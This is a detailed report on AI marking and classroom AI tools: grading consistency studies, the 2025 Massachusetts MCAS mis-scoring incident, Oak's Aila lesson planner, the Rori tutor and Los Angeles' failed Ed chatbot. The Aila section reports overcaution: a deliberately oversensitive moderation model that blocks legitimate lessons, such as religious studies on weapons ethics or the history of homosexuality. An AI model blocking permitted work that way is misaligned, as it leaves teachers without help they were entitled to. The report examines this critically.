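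Using several models seems to help more. In *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026) had three small models grade the work of 46 students in a university programming course, 20 times per answer. They combined the models' votes and flagged an answer for human review if agreement on the most common mark was below 70%. To simulate the review, they replaced each flagged mark with one from a randomly chosen human grader.

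On the four test assignments, any one model alone left many wrong marks unflagged because it kept repeating them. With the combined votes and the simulated review, between 85% and 91% of students' assignment grades fell within the range that human graders had given, and the rest were outside it by at most 0.4 points on a 10-point scale. Without the review, grades from the combined vote were outside the range by as much as 3.2 points.

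The combined system would have saved the human graders 26% to 58% of their time. Single models appeared to save up to 87%, but part of that came from leaving wrong marks unchecked. A school that compares products by time saved could easily pick the one that misses more errors.

Repeated voting doesn't catch an error that a model makes every time. In the team's earlier work, one rubric took off a point if a student didn't "explicitly mention division by zero", and GPT-4o often penalised students who had written that you cannot divide by 0. A model that reads a rubric this literally can give the same wrong score 20 times out of 20. After the researchers reworded the rubric, the share of wrong scores on that question fell from 45% to 14%, although the models were also different.

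Korthals and colleagues later repeated the test with larger models and suggest that models like GPT-5 might make human oversight of grading unnecessary. Data from 46 students on one course are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. The course also had detailed rubrics and human graders who agreed with each other unusually closely, and essays are a harder test of a model's grading.

### The same mark every time

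OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* reports a study of 761 psychology essays by students at three British universities. The project is led from the University of Cambridge, which announced the results in May 2026. The researchers compared the essays' normal university marks with marks from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, commercial models that newer ones have since replaced.

The researchers also had each model mark 100 of the essays repeatedly over five days. Gemini gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. These rates are high partly because the researchers had chosen the setting that minimizes randomness. Under that setting, a confidence score based on repeated marking would be close to 100% for most essays.

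The marks were much less likely to match the human ones. When the researchers combined the three models' marks, the combined mark fell in the same degree band as the human mark, such as a First or an Upper Second, for 63% of the essays from Cambridge, 53% from Nottingham and 35% from Manchester Metropolitan. The average across the universities is 50%, but the figure for all the essays is only about 44% because Manchester Metropolitan supplied most of them.

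Checking whether different models agree is a better test, but it also misses many wrong grades. All three models chose the same band for 56% of the essays. Even if every match with the human band were among these essays, the models' shared band would still differ from the human one in at least a fifth of them (12 of the 56 percentage points).

One reason is that the models shared a bias, and comparing models can't reveal a mistake they all make. All of them pulled marks towards the middle, so essays that a person had marked at 75 scored several points lower on average, and those marked at 50 scored several points higher. They also gave higher marks to longer essays and to those with a wider vocabulary, though these features were almost unrelated to the human marks.

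At Cambridge, the models agreed with people about as well as two human markers might be expected to agree with each other. But a student with an outstanding essay would have good reason to object to a marker who rarely gives high marks, even a consistent one.

In another study, stability and accuracy did go together. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model marked 435 handwritten exam scripts four times, using a list of yes-or-no criteria. For 59.5% of the scripts, the total varied by no more than one point out of 40, and the correlation with human marks was about 0.96. The model's marks varied more than those in the Cambridge-led study but were much closer to human marks. The average difference from the human mark was between 1.88 and 2.01 points in the individual runs and 1.87 when the four runs were averaged, so random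 variation explains very little of it.

Marking instructions can also shift grades in ways that a teacher wouldn't see by running the same instructions repeatedly. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, gave several 2026 models both a strict and a generous marking policy for 28 university maths exams. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the generous policy cut the average error in the exam total from 12.7 points to 8.0, but the correlation with human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34. The marks were closer to the human marks on average, but they put the students in a less accurate order.

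*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) distinguishes "consistency", which means that the AI reproduces its own marks, from "agreement", which means that its marks are close to an expert's. A school that is told an AI marker is "reliable" should ask which of the two the seller measured.

### A set of plausible marks instead of one

Another approach is to have the system return every mark that is reasonably likely. Conformal prediction builds this set so that it contains the right mark at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered the method in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026).

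Karim, Wang and Yuan (2025), in *Beyond the Score*, tested it on essays, including some by secondary-school students with marks from 2 to 12. They trained a model to give a probability to each possible mark. Then they took 268 marked essays that the model had not trained on and calculated a "surprise" for each:

surprise = 1 − P(the mark that people gave)

They chose a threshold q so that about 90% of these values were at or below it. For a new essay, the set contains every mark whose surprise is at or below q.

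Suppose q is 0.85, so a mark needs a probability of at least 15% to enter the set. If the model gives an essay a 20% chance of a 7, 45% of an 8 and 25% of a 9, with the other marks sharing the last 10%, the teacher sees "7, 8 or 9".

The sets contained the human mark for 91% of the test essays, just above the target. With the two better models, the sets held an average of about 2.7 or 2.8 of the 11 possible marks. The most likely mark was right only 54% of the time, so a set reflects the uncertainty better than a single mark, though it is less convenient. Karim and colleagues suggest treating sets with one mark as certain and sending essays with larger sets to a person. They don't report how many sets had only one mark, but with an average near three, a teacher would presumably have to read most of the essays.

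The 90% is an average over many essays, so it doesn't guarantee the same rate for any one pupil. If the sets contained the right mark for 95% of ordinary essays but only 45% of unusual ones, and a tenth of the essays were unusual, the overall rate would still be 90%. A system can also reach its target with sets that are too large to be useful. On English-language exam essays sorted into three bands, one model's sets contained 2.3 bands on average.

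Like CHiLLER's temperature, the threshold may not suit new kinds of work. In *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (2023), researchers used high-school computer science questions to set a threshold, with a target of 90% of sets containing the right answer. When they applied that threshold to business ethics questions, only about 83% of the sets did.

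Disagreement between human markers is another limit on these sets. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and machines grade law exams, describes a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 scripts. The highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.47 points apart on average, on a scale from 0 to 18, so a set that contains one grader's mark could easily miss another's.

### What confidence could mean for a comment

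Such a set can't be built for a comment, because comments have no scale. If an AI gave 90% confidence to the comment "You claim that pupils are tired but give no evidence", the 90% could be the probability that the comment is true, that a teacher would approve it, or that it would help the pupil write a better essay. These probabilities can differ, since a true comment may not help the pupil and a teacher in a hurry may approve a false one.

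Truth is the easiest of these to check, but long comments contain many claims. In the Cambridge-led study, human feedback averaged 100 to 200 words, and the AI's was three to eight times as long. If each claim has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, a comment with five claims has a 90% chance of being error-free, and one with 20 claims has a 67% chance. A separate score for each claim would be more useful than one for the whole comment, since it could direct the teacher to the doubtful sentence.

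Nagl proposes that an AI grader quote a passage from the student's answer for each judgement, so that ordinary software can easily catch invented quotations. But according to the review, a real quotation doesn't establish that the passage meets the criterion. Quoting also does little to check the comment about missing evidence, because the AI has no passage to quote when it has overlooked the sleep survey.

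Sapkota and Murshed propose a different check, in which an AI compares students' answers in small groups, along with their marks and the reasons for them. It flags problems such as unsupported feedback for the teacher to review. They tested the models' marks but not this check. An AI that reads the whole essay might detect the survey, but it could also repeat the original mistake.

*Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) applies conformal prediction to the ratings an AI judge gives to generated text, producing a range instead of a single rating. For school feedback, teachers could first rate a few hundred AI comments from 1 to 5. The system would then predict a range for each new comment. It would release a comment with a range of 4 to 5 but send one with a range of 2 to 5 to the teacher. The ranges would only be as good as the teachers' ratings, and teachers would have to read the full essays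 to rate the comments.

Until a school has tested something like this on its own feedback, it shouldn't use a model's confidence in a mark to decide whether anyone reviews the comment. The model can correctly give an essay 4 out of 6 and still give the pupil a false reason for the mark.

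## Massachusetts: a teacher finds 1,400 wrongly marked essays

In July 2025 a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some pupils' marks on the state test didn't match their essays. The state then found about 1,400 wrongly marked essays and corrected them before families received their results. The test is part of the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS). A contractor, Cognia, runs it for the state's Department of Elementary and Secondary Education (DESE), and a computer program gives essays their first mark.

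### Good average results before the fault

DESE had studied automated marking for years. Its *Analyzing the Use of Automated Scoring on Next-Generation MCAS Essays* (2019), a memo from the education commissioner to the state board, describes a pilot on one 2017 essay question in which the engine agreed very closely with expert markers. The engine then re-marked nearly 400,000 answers from the 2018 tests. Studies like these measure ordinary accuracy well but are poor at finding rare faults, because an engine that badly mismarks one essay in 500 can still agree with people on nearly all the others.

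The fullest public description of the 2025 system comes from neighbouring Rhode Island, which uses the same tests and, unless its report notes otherwise, the same marking procedures. According to Cognia and the Rhode Island Department of Education's *2025 RICAS Technical Report* (2026), a new company, Measurement Incorporated, took over the marking that year, and testing and reporting moved to new platforms. The company's marking engine calculates about 850 features of an essay, from word count to measures of style, and has a separate model for each essay question. In grades 3 to 5, it marks essays out of 7, with 0 to 4 points for ideas and 0 to 3 for conventions.

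Before the engine marked real tests, the company compared it with human markers on a separate set of essays. On a grade 3 question, agreement on the ideas score (measured by QWK) was 0.818 between the engine and people, and 0.837 between two people. The check used only 282 essays, and a fault as rare as the one in 2025 would affect, on average, about half an essay in a set that size. The check also tested only the marking model, so it couldn't reveal a fault in the software that carries marks into pupils' records.

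### From one classroom to 145 districts

Massachusetts schools get results months before families do. According to DESE's *Using MCAS Early Release Data* (2025), a set of slides for schools, the first files contain only results for questions with fixed answers, and later ones add the essay marks. Schools could also read about half of the grade 3–8 essays.

The Lowell teacher told the principal and district leaders about the mismatch in mid-July, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, then re-marked three essays. One seemed to be off by one point and another by two, which could be ordinary disagreement between markers. The third had scored zero out of seven, and she gave it six.

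The grade 3 and 4 reading and writing tests are worth 44 points each, according to DESE's slides, so six points would be about 14% of either test. A newsletter from ClassCloud, an education company, says the teacher taught third grade.

After DESE learned of the problem, Cognia investigated and had the affected essays marked again. DESE says this resolved the issue in early August. In September, after the local television station NBC10 reported on the problem, DESE confirmed that roughly 1,400 of 750,000 essays had been affected, across 145 districts.

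DESE also put the average at one or two students per affected district, which doesn't fit its other figures. With 1,400 essays across 145 districts, the average is almost ten essays per district. Students in the upper grades write two essays, but even if every affected student had both marked wrongly, the average would be nearly five students per district. Perhaps most districts had one or two affected students and a few had many more.

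### Why a random check can miss it

Of the 750,000 essays, 1,400 were wrongly marked. That is about 0.19%, or one in 536, so a small random check could easily miss them all.

| Essays checked at random | Faulty essays expected | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 83% |
| 500 | 0.9 | 39% |
| 1,600 | 3 | 5% |
| 75,000 (10% of all essays) | 140 | Practically zero |

Checks within a single district have the same problem. If a district had two faulty essays, a 10% sample would miss both about 81% of the time, and if it had ten, the sample would miss all of them about 35% of the time.

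A statewide 10% sample would almost certainly contain many faulty essays, but an auditor would still have to recognise them. Suppose the engine and a person normally give different marks to 30% of essays. The sample would then contain about 22,500 ordinary disagreements, and the 140 faulty essays would lower the agreement rate by less than 0.2 percentage points, too little to notice from that rate alone. Sorting the disagreements by size would work much better, because two markers who have both read an essay will rarely give it marks as far apart as zero and six.

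Correcting the faulty essays found in the sample would also fix only 140 marks. The other 1,260 would stand unless someone realised that the errors had a common cause and searched for the rest.

### Two accounts of the human check

The state and its contractor describe the human check differently. According to DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, the computer gives each grade 3–8 essay its first mark, and people give 10% of them a second. In grade 10, a person also marks every essay. A DESE spokesperson likewise told Boston.com that people mark 10% of essays to look for discrepancies between the marks.

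Cognia and the Rhode Island Department of Education describe a design in which expert markers decide the marks for a different 10% of essays, those with the lowest confidence scores. The engine's mark is final for the other 90%. This design produces no pairs of human and machine marks, they add, so nobody can compare the two marks for an essay.

Where the review failed depends on which account is right. If people marked a random 10% for comparison, they probably read more than 100 of the faulty essays, and either they or the people analysing the results missed the pattern. If people saw only the essays with the lowest confidence scores, with no random sample like the one in Texas, they would never have seen essays that were wrongly marked with high confidence.

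Crocker-Roberge suggested that the "90-10 ratio" of AI to human marking may not yet be accurate enough for important results. A larger random sample would contain more faulty essays, but 140 of them should already have been enough to reveal the problem. Checking a larger share of essays, chosen for low confidence, might not have turned up any faulty ones.

### What nobody has explained

DESE attributed the wrong marks to a temporary "technical issue". The engine may not have misjudged the writing, although news reports called it an AI mishap. The software that screens out blank or very short answers might have rejected full essays. The engine might have failed while marking, or it might have produced the right marks, which were then lost in transfer from Measurement Incorporated to Cognia. Each of these faults would need a different repair, and better training of the marking model would help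 with only one.

Neither DESE nor Cognia appears to have published a fuller account, so it is unclear how many of the 1,400 essays had received a zero, whether any marks had been too high, which grades were affected and why the human check didn't reveal the problem. The same company marked Rhode Island's tests, but it is unclear whether the fault affected them too.

The count of 1,400 depends on how Cognia searched. If it looked for one known sign of the fault, such as a zero on a long essay, it could have missed essays that had lost only a point or two. DESE says there was also a second check of the distribution of marks in randomly selected batches. That could reveal a fault concentrated in one batch, but if the wrongly marked essays were spread evenly, a batch of 1,000 would contain about two, too few to change the distribution noticeably.

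### Why a teacher could find it

A teacher who knows how a child writes has reason to doubt a zero before opening the essay. This knowledge probably helped more in choosing which essays to read than in judging them. Crocker-Roberge may never have met the pupil who wrote the third essay, but when she read it, she could see that it deserved far more than zero.

The teacher also needed to see the essay, and whether teachers could do so depended partly on the year. In DESE's *Early Release Data Webinar* (2025), a presenter said the state was going back to releasing about half of the grade 3–8 material, which it had not done the year before. A teacher who saw only the mark might have been surprised by it but would have had little evidence to show the district.

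The formal procedure helped less. DESE credited its discrepancy period, when districts can report problems with preliminary results each summer, but the Lowell teacher had raised the alarm about three weeks before it began. DESE's *2025 Assessment and Accountability Reporting Schedule* (2025) set the period for 6 to 11 August, four working days in the school holidays. DESE's examples of discrepancies were administrative, such as a missing test, a wrong student number or a medical absence. The slides also listed essays as "hand-scored", so a teacher who relied on them would have assumed that a person had given the zero.

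One report was enough to get all the known errors corrected, which is a major strength of this kind of check. Suppose teachers could read half of the 1,400 essays, and each of those 700 had a 0.5% chance of leading to a report. The chance of at least one report would be 97%. A smaller fault would be much harder to find this way. If only ten essays were wrong and teachers could read five of them, the chance of a report would be about 2.5%.

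### If nobody in Lowell had looked

Families couldn't have caught the error in July because schools were not allowed to show them the early results. Parents' reports were due in late September, but DESE had warned that those reports would not reflect discrepancies reported after 11 August. In Texas, by contrast, a parent could have asked for a rescore.

A child wrongly given a zero would probably have kept it, and the family might have concluded that the child couldn't write. The school might have concluded the same earlier. DESE lets schools use early results to plan summer programmes and support for pupils with special educational needs, so a wrong mark could influence a decision about a child even if the state corrected it in August.

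In *An open letter about AI grading children's essays*, Kang argues as a parent that marking errors harm pupils and schools, while the state, which can act against schools with low scores, has little at stake. This fault was probably too small to change many schools' results. In a district with 2,000 essays, ten marks that were each six points too low would lower the average by 0.03 points, but each of those ten children would lose six points out of seven.

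### What changed in 2026

The main change for families was the MCAS Family Portal, a website that shows them preliminary results. It lets many more people notice a surprising mark, but too late for the state to correct it through the discrepancy period. Districts could report discrepancies from 5 to 10 August, and the portal was due to open on 14 August, according to DESE's *2026 Assessment and Accountability Reporting Schedule* (2026). Opening it a week before the reporting period would let parents ask a teacher to look at an essay while the state was still accepting corrections.

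Schools could again download essays early, according to DESE's *MCAS Early Release Data* (2026). The reporting tool had categories for student numbers, special accommodations, participation and duplicate records, but still none for an essay mark that looked wrong.

DESE and Cognia do not appear to have announced any change to the automated marking itself. When DESE updated its scoring page on 26 September 2025, nine days after the Boston.com story, it still gave the share of grade 3–8 essays that people check as 10%. No heading in DESE's *Student Assessment Updates* from November 2025 to November 2026 mentions a change to how the computer marks essays.

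No similar fault seems to have become public in 2026. The repair may have worked, but this is weak evidence that it did, because the 2025 fault might also have stayed hidden if one teacher hadn't looked. A published comparison of human and computer marks on a random sample, with the largest gaps listed separately, would be better evidence.

The state could also use marks it already has to do part of what the teacher did. Grade 3 pupils can earn 34 points on questions with fixed answers. If a child earns most of those points but gets a zero for the essay, the system could send the essay to a person, whatever the engine's confidence score. Some of these children will have left the page blank, but a person can confirm that in seconds.

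Measurement Incorporated already tests its human markers by mixing in answers with known marks, equal to 5% of the answers they score. It could also put essays with known marks through the whole automated system, from the pupil's screen to the results file, and check that the right marks come out. It would need about 1,600 test essays to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one essay in 536.

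## When an output is blocked or a service stops: Oak's Aila and Los Angeles' Ed

Massachusetts had time to correct its faulty marks because families were still waiting for the results. A teacher planning tomorrow's lesson, or a pupil in the middle of a chat, needs an immediate fallback. Aila, a lesson planner from England, has a fallback for when its software blocks a single output. Ed, a school chatbot in Los Angeles, needed one for the whole service when its supplier collapsed in 2024.

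### Four checks on a lesson plan

Oak National Academy, a public body that makes lesson materials for schools, launched Aila in September 2024 for teachers of pupils aged 5 to 16. Aila ran on GPT-4o, which is now long out of date. Clark, Benton and colleagues (2025), who all work for Oak, describe four stages of safety in *Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools*.

First, Aila has detailed instructions on what suits each age group and the national curriculum. Second, a filter looks for attempts to manipulate the AI and stops them before they reach the model. Third, a separate AI model moderates what Aila has written. Finally, the teacher reviews the lesson before using it.

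The moderation model isn't given the teacher's request or Aila's instructions, so neither can influence its scores. It scores each section of the lesson on a five-point scale for different kinds of sensitive or harmful content, where 5 means no concern. Any score below 5 triggers a response, which is the strictest threshold the scale allows. The score measures how serious the content is, not how confident the model is in its judgement.

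Aila started with three categories: safe, content guidance and toxic. Oak has since added a fourth for topics on which it doesn't trust AI to write reliably. Oak National Academy's *Aila's safety guardrails* describes the current scheme:

| Category | Examples | What the teacher gets |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Ordinary content for the age group | The lesson plan |
| Content guidance | Puberty, war, science experiments | The lesson plan with a warning and advice |
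| Highly sensitive | First aid, current conflicts, suicide | A message that Aila can't plan this topic |
| Toxic | Making weapons, encouraging self-harm | A message that Aila has blocked the content |

### One lesson gets a warning and another is blocked

Suppose a teacher asks for a lesson on cannabis for 14-year-olds. The request is harmless, so it passes the filter. Aila's instructions steer the plan towards the health curriculum, and Aila suggests covering the drug's effects, the law and the impact on society. The moderation model then checks the draft. Drug use is a theme that calls for guidance, so the teacher should see a warning and advice to consult the school's policy on health education. She can carry on planning, change any section and download the result.

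Clark and colleagues explain how Aila could block an ordinary religious studies lesson for 15- and 16-year-olds about the ethics of weapons of mass destruction. If the lesson is titled "weapons of mass destruction", the moderation model has little text beyond that title at the start, and may class it as toxic. Aila then blocks the lesson and ends the session, and Oak's AI team gets an alert. If the model had assessed the finished lesson, it might only have added a warning.

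At launch, Oak suspended the accounts of users who created three or more toxic lessons, according to *Aila's safety guardrails explained* (Roberts, 2024). A teacher who kept trying the same title could therefore have lost access over a lesson that belongs in the exam course.

The teacher can contest the block on a form or use one of Oak's roughly 10,000 ready-made lessons, according to Oak National Academy's *Aila (Oak's AI Lesson Assistant)*, an official transparency record. For some highly sensitive topics, Oak also suggests other sources, such as the British Red Cross for first aid. The teacher loses some planning time, but her pupils still get a lesson.

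This makes excessive caution more acceptable in a lesson planner than in a tutor that a child is waiting for. But the caution affects some subjects more than others. Oak blocks lessons on the history of homosexuality or gender identity because the AI might stereotype or misrepresent people, so teachers have to plan those lessons without Aila.

### How often is the moderation wrong?

Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the moderation model's decisions aren't always consistent, and say they deliberately made it oversensitive. Before the launch, they compared its judgements with those of the experts who had written Oak's own lessons. They also took part in exercises where testers tried to make Aila produce harmful content. Later tests used more than 1,000 lessons Aila had written without a teacher's input, as well as lessons teachers had created.

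In *Building AI that's safe for the classroom*, Searle (2025) reports that a test on more than 10,000 of the teachers' lessons exposed two weak areas. One was recent events that the underlying model didn't know about, such as the 2024 US election. The other was topics that schools teach outside the national curriculum, such as outdoor learning.

The tests were misleading at first because they gave the moderation model finished lessons, whereas during planning it checked one section at a time. The results often differed, so the team changed the tests to feed in lessons by section too.

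Clark and colleagues don't report how many harmless lessons the system blocked or how many unsuitable ones it missed. Even a low rate of false alarms could affect many teachers, because an Aila plan has ten sections and the model checks each one. If it wrongly blocked 0.5% of harmless sections, and these errors were independent, about 5% of harmless lessons would be blocked. Teachers had created 45,000 lessons by the time of the paper, and 5% of those is more than 2,000. Oak could estimate both rates by having teachers classify a few hundred blocked lessons and a few hundred accepted ones without seeing the model's results.

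The moderation model is not given the teacher's request. This protects it from manipulation but causes some false alarms, because the model lacks context such as the fact that the weapons lesson is for religious studies. England's *Generative AI product safety standards* call for moderation based on "an appropriate contextual understanding of the conversation". Giving the model the lesson's subject, but not what the teacher typed, might be a reasonable compromise.

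### Only the teacher can catch an ordinary mistake

The moderation model checks for harmful and sensitive content, so it would probably pass a history lesson with a wrong date. This is one reason Aila gives its output only to teachers. The teacher agrees to each section as Aila builds the plan and can edit all the files afterwards. Oak National Academy's *AI Safety Policy* (2025) calls teachers the "final gatekeepers" and requires them to review the material. As with CoGrader, this doesn't guarantee that they read it carefully.

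In a randomised trial with 464 primary teachers in autumn 2025, those with Aila spent about 49 minutes less a week on preparation, and their resources were no worse, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend*. Many adapted the output before using it, which suggests that they had read it. The published summary gives no figure for how many of Aila's mistakes reached pupils.

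The trial also gives a rough idea of how much time teachers lose when a tool like this is unavailable. Teachers in the comparison group, who worked without Aila, spent about 49 minutes more a week. They could still use other AI tools, so a wider outage might take up more time. A short outage would have little effect, since teachers in the Aila group used it for only about 7% of their lessons.

### When the blocked message comes from a child

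Better figures on moderation are available for Rori, a WhatsApp maths tutor used mainly by low-income pupils in Sierra Leone, Liberia, Ghana and Rwanda. In *Safe Generative Chats in a WhatsApp Intelligent Tutoring System*, Levonian and Henkel tested a short chat in which pupils discussed learning through practice with GPT-3.5 before starting their maths. No teacher checked the model's messages before pupils saw them.

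Rori's filter checks every message against a list of swear words, then uses OpenAI's moderation software to score it from 0 to 1 for each kind of harmful content. If a pupil's message is mildly inappropriate, Rori asks for a better one. If the message suggests a serious danger, such as self-harm, Rori ends the chat, tells the pupil that "a real person needs to look at this", and explains that it won't reply until someone has, and an internal team gets an email.

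From February to May 2024, 8,168 pupils sent 54,384 messages. The filter flagged fewer than eight in 10,000, or at most 43. It flagged only one as high risk, and that was a false alarm. The message contained violent language but no sign of self-harm.

To look for missed cases, the researchers read 48 conversations in which a message had scored at least 0.1 without being flagged. In 40 of them, a pupil had written something that called for caution or correction. The model responded appropriately in 37 of those and ignored or sidestepped the problem in three. This search would have missed any worrying message that scored close to zero. In an earlier classroom test, the researchers found no missed cases in 100 randomly chosen conversations, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

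Levonian and Henkel think ending the chat is more ethical than having the AI respond to a serious disclosure, but admit it isn't ideal. A child who has just described abuse gets no reply until a member of the team reads the email. Levonian and Henkel suggest connecting the child to a person in the same chat or to someone at school.

### Los Angeles loses its moderators

The Los Angeles Unified School District, the second largest in the United States, hired the Boston start-up AllHere to build Ed. Ed combined a chatbot, depicted as a smiling sun, with an online platform that brought together pupils' records, assignments and grades. The district piloted it with about 1,000 students, launched it in March 2024 and then made it available to another 55,000, according to Education Week (2024).

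AllHere had promised extensive, round-the-clock human oversight. Its *Integrating "Humans in the Loop" for Effective AI* describes trained, background-checked staff who supervise chats and deal with emergencies. In its example, the chatbot tells a user that COVID-19 is a type of flu. A moderator then corrects the answer, which the user has already seen, and flags the conversation so that the team can find the cause. The company didn't say how many moderators it had or how quickly they would respond.

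Ed also had a simple fallback for single outputs. It answered only questions it recognised, and might respond to others with "Ask your teacher".

On 14 June 2024 AllHere sent most of its staff home without pay, and the district switched off the chatbot the same day. The Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD shelves its hyped AI chatbot to help students* (2024) reported that the district had paid AllHere about $3 million of a contract worth up to $6 million. A district official said there had been no sign of trouble before that day.

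The software may still have worked. AllHere's chief technology officer wrote on 20 June that he had stayed on with a very small team, mainly to prevent interruptions to Ed. But LAist's *Communities demand transparency after Ed, LAUSD's AI chatbot, fails* reports that the district had removed the chatbot because AllHere's staff could no longer supervise it. A spokesperson said it would return when the "human-in-the-loop aspect is re-established".

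Los Angeles was right to switch off the Ed chatbot, since a child in danger might otherwise have written to it when nobody was monitoring it. The original arrangement was weak because one company supplied both the AI and the people who checked it.

A district could plan for its own staff to take over emergencies, but it would probably have to limit the chatbot to answers that staff had checked in advance. If pupils sent 10,000 messages a day and Rori's rate applied, the software would flag fewer than eight, which one person could handle. The real number might be higher because Ed covered many more topics than Rori's short conversation. Correcting answers like the one about COVID-19 would be much harder because someone would have to read the replies. At ten seconds each, 10,000 replies would take about 28 hours to read.

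### What families still had, and what they knew

District officials said that the chatbot's sources of information were still on the Ed platform, where users could reach them through menus and links with a single login. This was a good fallback in principle, because the platform could run without the chatbot, but few families may have been able to use it. In late July, the Los Angeles Times' *Carvalho will appoint task force after collapse of company* (2024) reported that the system wasn't available at most schools and that it was hard to find anyone who had used any part of it since the launch.

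It is also hard to tell how much pupils lost. A district spokesperson refused to answer questions about the chatbot's performance, according to The Markup's *California's two biggest school districts botched AI deals* (2024).

The district explained the shutdown in statements to journalists, but it is unclear whether it also wrote to families. A question-and-answer page on its website apparently still said in July that all students would get Ed by the start of the next school year. About a month after the shutdown, parents and the teachers' union were still demanding answers, especially about data.

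The same district stopped AI use again in 2026, this time deliberately. In *LAUSD students barred from AI use*, Dale (2026) reports that software now blocks all generative AI tools on students' laptops and tablets. The announcement on 1 September surprised parents and the school board. The district had no time to prepare for AllHere's collapse, but it could have given notice of its own ban and told students what to use instead.

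### Pupils' data after the collapse

According to *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?* (Young, 2024), the contract gave the district ownership of all data from the project and required AllHere to delete a student's information on request. The district said that the same protections would apply whatever happened to the company. But the right to deletion is of limited use if the people who could delete the data have left.

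Chris Whiteley, a former senior engineer at AllHere, said the company had shared students' personal information with other companies unnecessarily and had processed seven of every eight chatbot requests on servers abroad. A district official said that such conduct would break the contract. Whiteley had emailed the district about his concerns before the company collapsed (Keierleber, 2024, *Whistleblower*). The district's inspector general then opened an inquiry (Keierleber, 2024, *L.A. schools probe charges its hyped, now-defunct AI chatbot misused student data*).

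AllHere filed for liquidation in August 2024 (Russ, 2024, *Schools Chatbot Co. Seeks Liquidation Amid Data Concerns*), and a court-appointed trustee took charge of its assets. Federal prosecutors demanded company documents from the trustee (Keierleber, 2024, *Feds zero in on maker of LAUSD's failed AI chatbot*) and in November charged AllHere's founder with fraud (Education Week, 2026). It remains unclear whether anyone deleted the pupils' data or what the inspector general found.

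### What a working fallback needs

A fallback needs a trigger, a person with time to respond, and material that works without the AI. Pupils and families need to know what has happened, and staff need a record of it. Someone should also test the whole plan beforehand.

| Requirement | Aila blocks a lesson | Ed loses its moderators | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A toxicity score below 5 | AllHere's announcement | Some, from Rori's filter |
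| Person with time | The teacher, with Oak's team behind her | No replacement announced | Little direct evidence |
| Material without AI | Ready-made lessons | Menus and links | Trials of hints and lesson planning |
| Notice | Message on the screen | Statements to the press | Good practice only |
| Record | Oak logs and reviews incidents | Unclear who kept the logs | Some, from Rori's logs |
| Rehearsal | Tests with harmful requests | None reported | Some for single outputs, none for outages |

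Los Angeles had an obvious reason to close the chat because AllHere lost nearly all its staff in one day. If the company had quietly cut its moderators from ten to two, the district might not have noticed. A contract could require the chat to close automatically whenever no moderator has been signed in for 15 minutes, regardless of what the supplier tells the district.

Putting a named person in charge is mostly common sense, but it doesn't help if that person works for the supplier that has just failed or is teaching when the alert arrives, so a school also needs a deputy.

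The best evidence on fallbacks concerns material that works without AI. In the LearnLM trial, pre-written hints were a usable but weaker substitute for live tutoring. The Aila trial suggests that teachers can manage without the planner if they have more time. Fallback material also has to be available when the AI service fails. Oak's ready-made lessons are on Oak's own website, which could go down at the same time as Aila, so teachers can download a few in advance to be safe.

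Rori's notice is a good model because it tells the pupil that the AI has stopped and that a person will look at the message, though no one seems to have tested whether such notices help. When a whole service is down, the notice has to reach families another way, such as by text message. It should say where to find the same help and whom to contact in an emergency.

Rori's researchers could find the three weak replies only because they had kept the conversations, but Ed shows the risk of leaving such records with a supplier. A district could keep its own log of alerts and corrections and have the supplier delete everything else after a fixed period.

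Before Rori's trial, 17 educators and designers tried to provoke bad responses in 57 conversations and identified 39 messages that the filter should have flagged. The researchers then adjusted the filter's thresholds. Neither Oak nor Los Angeles has described a similar exercise for a complete outage. A school could run one by switching off the AI during an ordinary lesson once a term and timing how long it takes for every pupil to have something useful to do.

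## Rules that require a human decision: England and the European Union

Ed had human moderators only because AllHere had promised them to the district. For some uses of AI in education, regulators require human oversight. England has a strict rule for marks that count towards qualifications and much weaker requirements for everyday feedback. The EU's AI Act covers more kinds of marking but probably doesn't require a person to look at every answer.

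### Marks that count towards a qualification in England

The Office of Qualifications and Examinations Regulation (Ofqual) regulates the organisations that award GCSEs, A levels and many vocational qualifications in England. In September 2023 it told them all that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. Ofqual (2024) gives two reasons: its rules require human judgement in marking decisions, and AI marks could be biased, inaccurate or hard to explain.

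Ofqual's definition of an assessor covers only people, whether they mark work themselves or review marks, according to Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*. Software can't meet that definition however accurately it marks, so Ofqual would have to change its rules before AI could mark alone. But Ofqual doesn't count simpler marking programs as AI if human experts have set out exactly how they award marks.

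In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, Williamson (2026) goes a little further and writes that AI as a "sole or primary marker" would not comply. But she calls the amount of human involvement needed for accountability a "key regulatory question", so Ofqual hasn't settled it. She sees more promise in using AI to check human marking.

Ofqual published a new version of its policy on 16 July 2026 and said in its announcement that the regulatory approach "remains the same". BATOD, an association for teachers of deaf children, reproduced the announcement in *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*. RM, an exam technology company that is adding AI marking to its own platform, comments in *The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment* that some countries want to move faster than Ofqual's requirements seem to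 allow.

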